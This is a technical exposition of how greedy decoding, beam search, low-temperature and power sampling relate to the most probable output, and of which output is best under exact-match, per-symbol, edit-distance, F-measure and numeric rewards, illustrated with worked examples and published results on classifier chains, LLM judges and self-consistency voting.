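A probability tree shows how this happens. Its root is the empty output, each branch adds one token, and each leaf is a complete output. Each branch is labeled with the probability of its token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a path from the root gives the probability of the partial output at the end of the path, which equals the total probability of the leaves below it.

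At each node, greedy decoding therefore moves to the child whose leaves have the largest total probability. The mode is the single most probable leaf, and the chosen child may not contain it.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Scalable Power Sampling*. A model is asked "what is 2+2?" and begins with either PLAN (probability 0.4) or GUESS (0.6). After PLAN it always writes CALC, then answers 4 with probability 0.95 and 5 with probability 0.05. After GUESS it answers immediately, giving 4 with probability 0.55 and 5 with probability 0.45.

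| Complete output | Probability |
|---|---|
| PLAN, CALC, 4 | 0.38 |
| PLAN, CALC, 5 | 0.02 |
| GUESS, 4 | 0.33 |
| GUESS, 5 | 0.27 |

Greedy decoding takes GUESS and then 4, an output with probability 0.33. The mode starts with PLAN and has probability 0.38, so the regret under exact match is 0.05. GUESS wins the first comparison because it pools 0.33 and 0.27, although neither is as large as 0.38. (Both outputs end in the right answer, so a grader who read only the last token would see no difference. Exact match compares the whole output.)

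Greedy decoding loses more as the likelier token's probability spreads over more continuations. If the 0.6 after GUESS were split evenly among 100 continuations, greedy decoding would return an output with probability 0.006, while the mode would still have probability 0.38.

### The worst case for a chain of binary labels

In *An Analysis of Chaining in Multi-Label Classification*, Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier (2012) worked out how badly greedy decoding can do with a perfect model in the case of classifier chains. A classifier chain assigns $m$ yes-or-no labels to one input, such as whether a news article covers each of $m$ topics. It has one classifier per label, which predicts that label's probability from the input and all the earlier labels. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole label vector, just as a language model multiplies next-token probabilities.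 The original chaining method also predicts greedily, so it amounts to greedy decoding with a vocabulary of two tokens and a fixed length $m$.

Their theorem assumes exact probabilities and gives the largest possible regret over all distributions:

$$\text{exact match: } \frac12-2^{-m},\qquad\qquad \text{per-symbol reward: } 1-\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}2^{-i}.$$

They omit the proof, but a short one exists. With two options, the symbol that greedy decoding picks always has a conditional probability of at least $\tfrac12$. Suppose its output first differs from the mode at position $j$. Let $P$ be the probability of the prefix they share, and $c\ge\tfrac12$ the conditional probability of the greedy choice at $j$. The mode lies in the other branch, so its probability is at most $P(1-c)$. The greedy output has probability at least $P\,c\,2^{-(m-j)}$, because each of the remaining $m-j$ choices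 at most halves it. The regret is therefore at most

$$P\big[(1-c)-c\,2^{-(m-j)}\big],$$

which is largest when $P=1$, $c=\tfrac12$ and $j=1$. That gives $\tfrac12-2^{-m}$.

For per-symbol reward, let $g_i$ be the greedy symbol at position $i$. If the other symbol is more likely at that position, switching to it raises the expected reward there by $1-2\,p(y_i=g_i\mid x)$. The probability that $y_i=g_i$ is at least the probability that the first $i$ symbols all match the greedy output, which is at least $2^{-i}$. So position $i$ contributes at most $1-2\cdot2^{-i}$, and averaging over the $m$ positions gives the formula.

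One distribution reaches both limits. Start with a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. After a 0, every later symbol is 0. After a 1, flip again for the next symbol, and continue in the same way. For $m=3$ the outputs are:

| Output | Probability | Expected per-symbol reward |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/2 | 17/24 ≈ 0.71 |
| 100 | 1/4 | 17/24 ≈ 0.71 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 13/24 ≈ 0.54 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 7/24 ≈ 0.29 |

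If ties go to 1, greedy decoding picks 1 every time and returns 111. In general, the all-ones output has probability $2^{-m}$ and the all-zeros output has probability $\tfrac12$, so the regret under exact match is $\tfrac12-2^{-m}$. If ties go to 0, raising each probability of a 1 slightly above one half still makes greedy decoding return all ones, with regret as close to $\tfrac12-2^{-m}$ as desired.

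Position $i$ holds a 1 with probability $2^{-i}$. The all-ones output therefore earns $\frac1m\sum_i 2^{-i}$ per symbol and the all-zeros output earns one minus that, which gives the per-symbol limit. With ten symbols, greedy decoding would earn about 0.10 per symbol, coin flips would earn 0.50, and the best output would earn about 0.90.

The per-symbol formula in the 2012 paper has $1/m$ where it should have $2/m$. The earlier workshop version, *Joint Mode Estimation in Multi-Label Classification by Chaining*, has the correct $2/m$. Greedy decoding is optimal for a single label, so the regret must be zero when $m=1$, but the formula with $1/m$ would give 0.5.

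For two symbols, both limits equal 0.25. The two-symbol example had a regret of 0.08 on exact match, which is far below the limit, and 0.18 on per-symbol reward, which is closer to it. As $m$ grows, the exact-match limit approaches 0.5 and the per-symbol limit approaches 1. Dembczyński and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding suits exact match better, as a rough way of finding the mode.

Generating the symbols in a different order sometimes helps. In the worst-case distribution, starting from the last symbol would lead to the all-zeros output. But Dembczyński and colleagues state that no choice of order can remove the regret in general, and a distribution over three-symbol outputs confirms this. Suppose 000 has probability 0.28, 110, 101 and 011 have 0.20 each, and 111 has 0.12. Whichever position comes first, it holds a 1 with probability $0.20+0.20+0.12=0.52$, so greedy decoding picks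 1 and misses the mode, 000, ending at an output of probability 0.20. The distribution is symmetric in the three positions, so every order gives the same regret of 0.08.

### A search with a guarantee

A decoder that can return to earlier choices can do better. Dembczyński and colleagues propose a search that keeps a list of partial outputs, sorted by probability, and a threshold of $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is a whole number between 1 and $m$. At each step the search removes the most probable partial output, extends it by 0 and by 1, and adds each extension whose probability is at least $2^{-k}$ to the list.

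If a complete output reaches the top of the list, it is the mode. Extending a partial output can only lower its probability, so nothing else on the list can lead to a more probable output, and everything the search dropped was below the threshold.

The list may also become empty, which means no complete output has probability at least $2^{-k}$. The search then returns to the partial outputs whose extensions both fell below the threshold, completes each greedily, and returns the most probable result. One of these partial outputs always lies on the greedy path, so the result is at least as probable as the greedy output.

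The probabilities of all partial outputs of a given length sum to 1, so at most $2^k$ of them can have a probability of $2^{-k}$ or more. Over $m$ lengths, the search therefore needs on the order of $m2^k$ steps. Its regret under exact match is at most $2^{-k}-2^{-m}$, which equals the bound for greedy decoding when $k=1$ and falls to zero when $k=m$. With $k=7$, the search takes about $128m$ steps and finds any mode whose probability is at least $1/128$.

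This guarantee weakens quickly as the text gets longer. If each token of the mode has a conditional probability of 0.9, a 100-token output has a probability of about $2^{-15}$ and a 1,000-token output about $2^{-152}$. A threshold low enough to include the longer output would allow far too many partial outputs, although a particular model may have many fewer than the limit permits. The guarantee is also consistent with Pachet and Roy's proof that finding the mode is NP-hard, because the mode in their construction has probability $2^{-m}$, so the search would need about $m2^m$ steps.

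Dembczyński and colleagues tested the search on ten data sets with 6 to 103 labels, using logistic regression for each link of the chain. They compared a threshold of 0.5, which amounts to greedy decoding, with an exact search for the model's mode. They also trained a separate classifier for each label, without using the other labels. The table shows the exact-match reward for six of the data sets, calculated from their error rates.

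| Data set | Labels | Greedy decoding | Exact mode | Separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 6 | 0.583 | 0.615 | 0.491 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.248 | 0.282 | 0.188 |
| Yeast | 14 | 0.213 | 0.239 | 0.158 |
| Enron | 53 | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.114 |
| Mediamill | 101 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.098 |
| Reuters | 103 | 0.385 | 0.402 | 0.311 |

On the other four data sets, the exact search changed the reward by less than 0.01. Its largest gain was 0.034, on Emotions, where the theorem's upper bound on regret is 0.484. Greedy decoding thus came much closer to the mode than it would in the worst case. The exact search took at most about 2.5 times as long as greedy decoding. The models had learned their probabilities from data, so these gains measure the benefit of exact search when the probabilities are imperfect.

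The methods ranked differently on per-symbol reward. On Scene, the separate classifiers scored 0.898, the exact mode 0.893, and greedy decoding 0.885. Each separate classifier estimates the overall probability of its own label, which is the quantity needed to maximize per-symbol reward.

### What a wider beam repairs

Beam search with a beam of $B=2$ partial outputs finds the mode in the PLAN example and in the worst-case distribution above, because it keeps both possible first tokens after the first step.

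Beam search that keeps $B$ partial outputs always finds a mode with probability above $1/(B+1)$, whatever the vocabulary size. Suppose it drops the partial output that leads to the mode. The $B$ partial outputs it keeps are each at least as probable as the dropped one, and these $B+1$ probabilities sum to at most 1. The dropped partial output therefore has probability at most $1/(B+1)$, and the mode cannot be more probable than that. So regret under exact match is always below $1/(B+1)$. For greedy decoding, $B=1$ and the limit is one half.

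When the mode's probability is below $1/(B+1)$, beam search of width $B$ can still miss it, because it ranks partial outputs by the total probability of their completions. Suppose one first token has probability 0.30 and leads to a single output, while two others have probability 0.35 each and lead to ten equally likely outputs each. A beam of width two drops the first token with probability 0.30 and returns an output with probability 0.035. A beam of width three finds the mode here, but would miss it if four first tokens were each more probable than the mode's first token and split their probability among many outputs.

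*Learning Optimal Tree Models under Beam Search* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in recommendation systems, which may have to pick a few items from tens of millions within milliseconds. A common method places the items at the leaves of a tree and trains a scorer at each node to estimate the probability that at least one item below that node is relevant to the user. Beam search then follows the best-scoring nodes down to the items.

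Such a score again pools many options. If two items are each relevant with probability 0.7, independently, the node above them has a score of $1-0.3^2=0.91$. A node above one item with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0 has a score of 0.90. Beam search with a width of one therefore chooses the first node and misses the best item, which has probability 0.9.

Zhuo and colleagues built random binary trees over 1,000 items, with relevance probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They measured regret as the gap in average relevance between the best $k$ items and the $k$ items found by a beam of width $k$. When they estimated the node probabilities from 100 samples, the regret was 0.095 for a beam width of 1 and 0.042 for a width of 50. With exact node probabilities, it fell to 0.059 and 0.011 but did not disappear.

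A tree model is called Bayes optimal under beam search if the search always returns the $k$ most relevant items. This holds if each node's score equals the relevance of the most relevant item below it. Beam search can then drop a node only if $k$ other nodes each contain an item at least as relevant as the best item below the dropped node.

The true relevance of each item is unknown, so they approximate this score with the model itself. Working up from the leaves, they give each node the training label of whichever child the current model scores higher. They also train on the nodes that beam search visits under the current model, whereas earlier methods chose the training nodes from the correct answers. They prove that, with a flexible enough model, a stable solution of this procedure is Bayes optimal under beam search, provided that every node receives some weight in training. Their practical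 version trains only on visited nodes, so the proof does not cover it, but adding random nodes made little difference in their experiments.

On a data set of Amazon book reviews, where each search returned 200 items, the new method found 16.4% of all relevant items, compared with 12.6% for the best earlier tree method. On a shopping data set, the share rose from 14.8% to 15.7%. Most of the improvement came from training on the visited nodes. The Amazon figure was 16.2% without the corrected labels and 13.7% without the visited nodes. Pooling probabilities causes regret even with exact scores, but in these trained systems it seems to have mattered less than the choice of training nodes.

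The same remedy would work in principle for a language model. If each next token's score were the probability of the most likely complete output that extends the current prefix with that token, greedy decoding would return the mode. But computing those scores exactly requires finding the most likely completions, the hard problem that greedy decoding avoids.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole outputs

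Lowering the temperature has the same blind spot as greedy decoding. A temperature of $1/\alpha$, with $\alpha>1$, raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Another way to favour probable outputs is to sharpen the distribution over complete outputs, which gives the power distribution,

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)^\alpha}.$$

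Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that people often confuse the power distribution with low-temperature sampling, and prove that they differ. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the power distribution concentrates on the mode and low-temperature sampling becomes greedy decoding. The gap between the mode and the greedy output is thus the limiting case of a difference that exists at every $\alpha$ above 1.

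The weights on the first token $v$ make the difference clear. They are proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_{y\,:\,y_1=v}p(y\mid x)\Big)^{\alpha}\ \text{ for low temperature,}\qquad \sum_{y\,:\,y_1=v}p(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\ \text{ for the power distribution.}$$

Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of a token's possible continuations and then sharpens the total, while the power distribution sharpens the probability of each complete output before adding. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to temperature sampling rescaling probabilities at every token, whereas the power distribution rescales them only once, over complete outputs.

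In the PLAN example with $\alpha=4$, low temperature raises the probability of GUESS from 0.6 to about 0.84, while the power distribution lowers it to about 0.45, making PLAN the more likely start. Even when the two methods favor the same first token, they can assign it different probabilities. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) with $\alpha=2$, the probability of the less likely first token drops from 0.4 to 0.31 under low temperature and to 0.21 under the power distribution. The power distribution lowers it further because all of that token's continuations are uncertain.

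Karan and Du also work out when the preference reverses. If one token has probability $\varepsilon$ and a single possible completion, and another has a larger probability $\varepsilon'$ spread evenly over $N$ completions, the power distribution favours the first token whenever $\varepsilon>\varepsilon'/N^{1-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=4$ and $N=16$, this happens when the first token's probability is more than one eighth of the second's.

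Ji and colleagues turn the difference into a correction factor. Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token is

$$\pi_\alpha(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\alpha}\;\zeta(y_t),\qquad \zeta(y_t)=\sum_{y_{>t}}p(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{\le t})^{\alpha}.$$

The first factor alone gives ordinary low-temperature sampling. The factor $\zeta$ is large when the token leads to a few probable completions and small when it leads to many improbable ones. It is about 0.81 for PLAN and 0.13 for GUESS, a large enough difference to outweigh GUESS's higher initial probability. Computing $\zeta$ exactly requires summing over every possible completion, so practical methods have to approximate or avoid it.

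Karan and Du avoid it with a Metropolis–Hastings sampler. It extends the output by a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, regenerates everything after that position, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probabilities of the old and new versions. After ten attempts it moves to the next block. On average this generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Ji and colleagues instead estimate $\zeta$ for eight candidates at a time, using eight sampled continuations for each. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). For comparison, the last row shows a version further trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

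| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.498 | 0.329 | 0.278 |
| Low temperature ($\alpha=4$) | 0.628 | 0.524 | 0.303 |
| Power sampling, Karan and Du's method | 0.706 | 0.622 | 0.318 |
| Power sampling, Ji and colleagues' method | 0.708 | 0.756 | 0.349 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.740 | 0.561 | 0.354 |

Low temperature alone accounts for more than half of the gain on MATH500, and power sampling does not always beat it. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, low temperature scored 0.430 on GPQA and Ji and colleagues' method scored 0.364. But in the slowest case for the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, their method cut the time per question from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) sped up the original sampler by up to 12.6 times by regenerating text near the positions where the next token is most uncertain.

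Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these samplers reach the power distribution. They examined the method of *Power-SMC*, which generates many partial outputs in parallel and periodically replaces those with low weights with copies of the others. With 64 partial outputs at the start, the effective number fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final outputs came from only six distinct beginnings.

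They then tried a much simpler method, close to a randomised beam search. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable of 16 partial outputs and duplicates them. On MATH500 this scored 70.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for Power-SMC, and the two methods tied at 76.9% with the instruction-tuned version of the model. On GPQA it scored about 2 to 3 percentage points below Power-SMC, but another simple method matched or beat Power-SMC there. That method generates complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The gains therefore seem to come mainly from selecting probable outputs.

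Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution directly, and these models came closer to it than the samplers had. The instruction-tuned Qwen model improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4% on MATH500, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. A smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, gained about two points on MATH500 but still scored below Power-SMC. The original Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short outputs, which tend to have higher probability because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together.

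All these benchmarks score the final answer or a program's behaviour, so many different outputs can get the same score, whereas under exact match only one output counts as correct. This difference matters most when a system samples several outputs and takes a majority vote on the answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight outputs per question and weighted the votes as the power distribution with $\alpha=4$ would. The weighting lowered the score relative to equal votes in seven of nine model-benchmark pairs, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

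In one of their settings, the weighting raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.433 to 0.464 but lowered its average lead over the strongest wrong answer from 0.132 to $-0.072$. Several moderately probable solutions can support the same correct answer, and sharpening each solution separately lets one highly probable wrong solution outweigh them all. Greedy decoding misses the mode because it adds up the probabilities of different outputs, but that sum is the right quantity to compare when the outputs share an answer and the reward counts only the answer.

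## When is the most probable whole output not the best one?

A decoder that always found the mode of a perfect model would have zero regret under exact match, where an output with a single mistake earns nothing. Many rewards give partial credit. A translation with one wrong word is still useful, and a temperature forecast that misses by one degree is better than one that misses by ten. Under such a reward, an output's expected reward also depends on the probability of similar outputs. The mode can have little probability around it, so another output may have a higher expected reward.

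### Choosing each symbol separately

Take per-symbol reward on an output of $m$ symbols. Exchanging the order of the two sums in its expected value gives

$$V(\hat y\mid x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb 1[y_i=\hat y_i]=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m P(y_i=\hat y_i\mid x),$$

where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each term on the right contains only one symbol of the output. As in the two-symbol example, the best output therefore takes the most probable symbol at each position separately. A symbol's probability at a position is the total probability of all outputs that have it there.

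These position-wise modes can combine into an output that never occurs. Suppose the correct answer is 110, 101 or 011, each with probability 1/3. Each position is 1 with probability 2/3, so the best output is 111. It always matches the correct answer in two of the three positions, so it scores 2/3. Any of the three possible answers scores 1 when it is correct and 1/3 when it is not, for an average of 5/9.

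The output 111 is sensible if the symbols are tags on a photograph, where two correct tags out of three are useful. If the symbols are the digits of a door code, 111 is worthless because it is certain to be wrong, so exact match is the better reward.

The same predictions can have different best outputs under different rewards. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (Nguyen, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2020) describes a group of classifiers that predict 000 with probability 1/4, more often than any other output, although each position holds a 1 with probability 9/16. (This happens if 111, 110, 101 and 011 each have probability 3/16.) A vote on whole outputs returns 000, which is best for exact match, while a vote at each position returns 111, which is best for per-symbol reward. Most methods for combining classifiers vote position by position regardless of the reward.

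*A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues, 2020) constructs a family of rewards between these two by giving weight to groups of symbols that are correct together. One example is the share of pairs of positions in which both symbols are correct. In the distribution above, 111 has an expected reward of 0.375 on this measure and 000 has 0.25, so 111 remains the better output until the reward requires all three symbols to be correct at once. Computing these values requires the joint probabilities of pairs of symbols, which the probabilities at each position do not determine.

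Using the rule for one reward when another applies can greatly reduce the expected reward. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012) prove in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* that choosing the most probable symbol at each position can lose almost 0.5 in expected exact-match reward. For example, suppose that outputs have 100 binary symbols, the all-zeros output has probability 0.49, and the other 0.51 is divided equally among the 100 outputs that contain a single 0. Each position then holds a 1 with probability $0.51\times0.99\approx0.505$, so the position-wise rule returns all ones, which never occurs. The loss cannot reach 0.5, because an output with at least half the probability also contains the most probable symbol at every position.

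In the opposite direction, they show that the mode's expected per-symbol reward can be up to $(m-2)/(m+2)$ below the best output's when the output length $m$ is greater than 3. A distribution that approaches this limit has $m+2$ almost equally likely outputs: all zeros, all ones, and the $m$ outputs with a single 0. If all zeros is slightly more likely than the others, it is the mode, but its expected reward is about $2/(m+2)$ per symbol, compared with about $m/(m+2)$ for all ones. For ten symbols, these rewards are about 0.17 and 0.83.

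### Text of varying length

Two texts often do not line up word for word. If one has an extra word at the start of a sentence, every later word shifts, and per-symbol reward counts nearly all of them as wrong. Edit distance avoids this by measuring the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.

Suppose a sentence has three equally likely translations: "the black cat sleeps", "the cat sleeps soundly" and "today the cat sleeps". Any two of them are two edits apart, so each has an average distance of $4/3$ edits to the three translations. The sentence "the cat sleeps" is one edit from each, so its average distance is 1. No sentence has a smaller average distance, because its distances to any two of the translations must add up to at least 2.

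As with 111, the best output has zero probability under the model, but here the position-wise rule would not produce it. The translations have "black", "cat" and "the" as their second words, so no word is a clear choice there, and the rule would give a sentence of four words. Under edit distance, the value of a word depends on how the whole output aligns with each possible answer, so in general the decoder needs the probabilities of whole texts.

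### Sets of labels

Some tasks call for a set, such as the topics of an article or all the correct answers to a question. A set can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each label in the set, but per-symbol reward is often a poor measure for such strings. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that most labels are absent from most items, so a classifier that never assigns a label scores well.

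A common alternative is the F-measure, here computed for each item separately:

$$F(y,\hat y)=\frac{2\,|y\cap\hat y|}{|y|+|\hat y|},$$

where the bars count labels and $F=1$ if both sets are empty. The F1 score discussed earlier was a ratio of totals over a whole population. The item-wise version is an ordinary label-matching reward, so each item has its own best output.

The probabilities of the individual labels are not enough to find the output with the highest expected F-measure. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with four labels, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. In one distribution, exactly one label is present each time, and the best output is label 1 alone, with an expected F of 0.5. In another distribution with the same label probabilities, no label is present half the time, and otherwise label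 1 appears together with one of the others. The best output is then the empty set, which has an expected F of 0.5, compared with 1/3 for label 1 alone.

The missing information is how many labels accompany each one. If the output has $k$ labels, its expected F is a sum of one weight per chosen label:

$$\Delta_{ik}=\sum_{s=1}^m\frac{2\,P(\text{label } i \text{ is present and } s \text{ labels are present in all})}{s+k}.$$

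For each size $k$, the best set consists of the $k$ labels with the largest weights. The algorithm finds this set for every $k$ from 1 to $m$ and compares the results with the empty set, whose value is the probability that no label is present. It needs $m^2+1$ numbers from the distribution. For 20 labels, that is 401, while the full distribution has more than a million.

Treating the labels as independent is a common shortcut that can fail. Suppose an item has no labels with probability 0.9 and all 100 labels with probability 0.1. Each label then has probability 0.1, so a method that assumes independence puts the chance of an empty set at $0.9^{100}$, about 0.00003. It outputs all 100 labels, for an expected reward of 0.1, while the empty set would earn 0.9. Waegeman and colleagues prove that the regret of such methods can approach 1 as the number of labels grows.

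The other shortcut is to output every label whose probability exceeds some threshold. In another of their examples, an item has label 1 alone with probability 0.39, no labels with probability 0.21, and each of two six-label sets with probability 0.20. Label 2 belongs to both sets, so it is the most probable label, at 0.40. Yet the best output is label 1 alone, which has an expected reward of 0.39. Any threshold low enough to include label 1 also includes label 2, and the best output from any threshold has an expected reward of 0.36.

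Outputting the mode can lose nearly all of the F-measure. Waegeman and colleagues give its largest possible regret, for $m>2$, as

$$\frac{m\,(2m^2-m-2)}{(2m-1)(m^2+m+4)},$$

which is about 0.87 for 10 labels and 0.99 for 100. A distribution that approaches this limit gives almost equal probability to the empty set, the full set, and every set that lacks one or two labels, with the empty set slightly ahead. The mode is then the empty set, although the correct answer nearly always contains most of the labels.

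Waegeman and colleagues give 0.5 as the position-wise rule's largest possible regret, but five labels are enough to exceed it. Suppose exactly two of the five are present and all ten pairs are equally likely. Each label has probability 0.4, so the position-wise rule outputs the empty set and receives zero reward. Outputting all five labels gives a reward of $2\times2/(2+5)\approx0.57$. As the number of labels grows, with just under half of them present, the regret approaches 2/3.

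In the experiments with learned models, no method for maximizing F was consistently best. The exact algorithm must estimate more numbers from the data than the shortcuts do, and errors in these estimates can cancel its advantage.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, built such outputs from language model responses. For questions with several correct answers, they drew 20 responses, converted each into a set, and kept every element that appeared in at least half of the sets. The table gives the average number of elements that each method wrongly included or left out.

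| Model | Greedy decoding | Most common sampled set | Sampled set closest to the others | Majority vote on each element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.927 | 0.856 | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.714 | 0.692 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.045 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.623 | 0.563 | 0.551 | 0.525 |

For all four models, building a new set did better than choosing one of the sampled sets. On trivia questions with a single answer and exact-match reward, the best rule improved on greedy decoding by at most 0.002. The gains on sets were largest when the responses varied most.

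Voting on each element can return the empty set. In one of their examples, a model asked which oceans border the USA answers "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian" equally often. No ocean appears in half the responses, so the vote includes none of them. This is correct under a reward that penalizes a wrong inclusion as much as an omission, but a user might prefer a guess.

### Mean, median and mode

With numerical answers, partial credit usually depends on distance. If the cost of guessing $a$ when the answer is $y$ is the squared error, its expected value separates into two parts:

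$$\mathbb E[(y-a)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(y)+(\mathbb E[y]-a)^2.$$

The guess $a$ affects only the second part, which is zero when $a$ is the mean. For absolute error, raising the guess slightly brings it closer to every answer above it and further from every answer below it. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above the guess, so the best guess is the median.

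Developers often use one language model as a judge to grade the output of another. Suppose a judge gives probability 0.4 to a score of 5, 0.3 to a score of 2 and 0.3 to a score of 1. Greedy decoding returns 5, even though the combined probability of a 1 or a 2 is 0.6.

| Guess | Probability of exact match | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 0.40 | 2.10 | 7.50 |
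| 2 (median) | 0.30 | 1.50 | 3.90 |
| 2.9 (mean) | 0 | 1.68 | 3.09 |

If the score must be a whole number, 3 has the lowest expected squared error, 3.10, even though the model gives 3 a probability of zero.

Lukasik and colleagues tested these rules on three sizes of PaLM-2, a 2023 family of Google models. When the task was to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, replacing the greedy answer with a weighted mean of 16 samples reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. On star ratings of Amazon reviews, using the median reduced the mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model, but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. Lukasik and colleagues found that larger models sometimes spread their predictions less, and when nearly all the probability is on one number, the mean, median and mode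 are almost the same.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports larger gains for LLM judges. The judges scored the two responses in each pair separately from 1 to 9, and the response with the higher score won. The study compared the winners with human preferences, giving half a point for a tie. Across several models, prompts and test sets, using the mean score was more accurate than using the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows the results on RewardBench, which has 2,985 such pairs, for judges that scored without first writing an explanation.

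| Judge | Accuracy with mode | Accuracy with rounded mean | Accuracy with mean | Share of ties under mode | Accuracy of mean on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie earned half a point. Using the mean raised the average on those pairs to 0.72 points, which accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained overall. For Llama, breaking ties accounts for about 6.7 of 7.1 points. Rounding the mean to a whole number brings back many ties and removes most of the advantage. A finer scale did not help greedy decoding with GPT-4o, which still tied on 20% of the pairs when scoring from 1 to 99.

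This test rewards naming the preferred response, so the optimal rule is to choose the response with the higher probability of being preferred. The mean score is a good stand-in for that probability because it retains small differences that the mode discards. These results are therefore weaker evidence about squared error than they might seem.

The mean score also works well only if the model's probabilities are good. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) reports results for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Before the model was trained for judging, its mean score had an average correlation of only 0.247 with the reference scores over four test sets. Greedy decoding reached 0.488 after ordinary likelihood training on about 100,000 graded examples. Regression-aware fine-tuning, a method by Lukasik and other colleagues that trains the model to reduce the squared error of its mean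 score, reached 0.623. That method changes both the training and the decoding rule, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

Chiang and colleagues object that likelihood training treats all wrong numbers alike. *REAL* (2026), which adds reinforcement learning to their approach, makes the same objection. This would not matter for a model that had learned the true distribution perfectly, because the mean of that distribution minimizes expected squared error. It does matter for models that learn from limited data and must make some errors, because likelihood training does not push them towards numerically smaller errors.

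In experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, having a judge model write an explanation before scoring had mixed effects. It narrowed the distribution of scores, reducing GPT-4o's average standard deviation on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy of Llama's mean score fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. The full distribution of scores is an average over all the explanations the model might write, but the judge wrote only one, by greedy decoding, so its final probabilities reflected only that explanation.

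### Many reasoning paths to one answer

The same issue arises whenever a model writes out its reasoning before answering and the reward looks only at the answer. A complete output then consists of a reasoning path $r$ and a final answer $a$, and the value of an answer is the total probability of all the paths that end in it:

$$V(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r,a\mid x).$$

Suppose one complete output has probability 0.3 and ends in answer A, while seven others have probability 0.1 each and end in answer B. The most probable output gives A, which is correct with probability 0.3. B is correct with probability 0.7, so the Bayes decision rule chooses B.

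When a model has too many paths to add up, sampling estimates the total probability of each answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sample several outputs, discard the reasoning and return the most common answer. This method, which they call self-consistency, amounts to a majority vote. In the example, a single sample earns an average reward of $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. A vote among three samples earns 0.61 and among five 0.63, and the average approaches 0.70 as the number of samples grows.

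The original gains were large for PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022. With 40 samples per question, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. On the algebra questions of AQuA, it rose from 35.8% to 48.3%. UL2, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its complete output, but accuracy on GSM8K was only 59.9%. Sampling already draws probable paths more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice. In the example, answer A would receive an expected weight of $0.3^2=0.09$ and answer B $7\times0.1^2=0.07$, so A would tend to win the vote. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, the weights became nearly equal and accuracy rose to 74.1%.

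More recent models make fewer errors for voting to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) sampled up to 15 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500 and combined them with another model call instead of a plain vote. Accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6%, but this took about 15 times as many tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, gained 0.4 percentage points from 20 responses on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. Loo used only 250 questions with that model, so the gain is one question.

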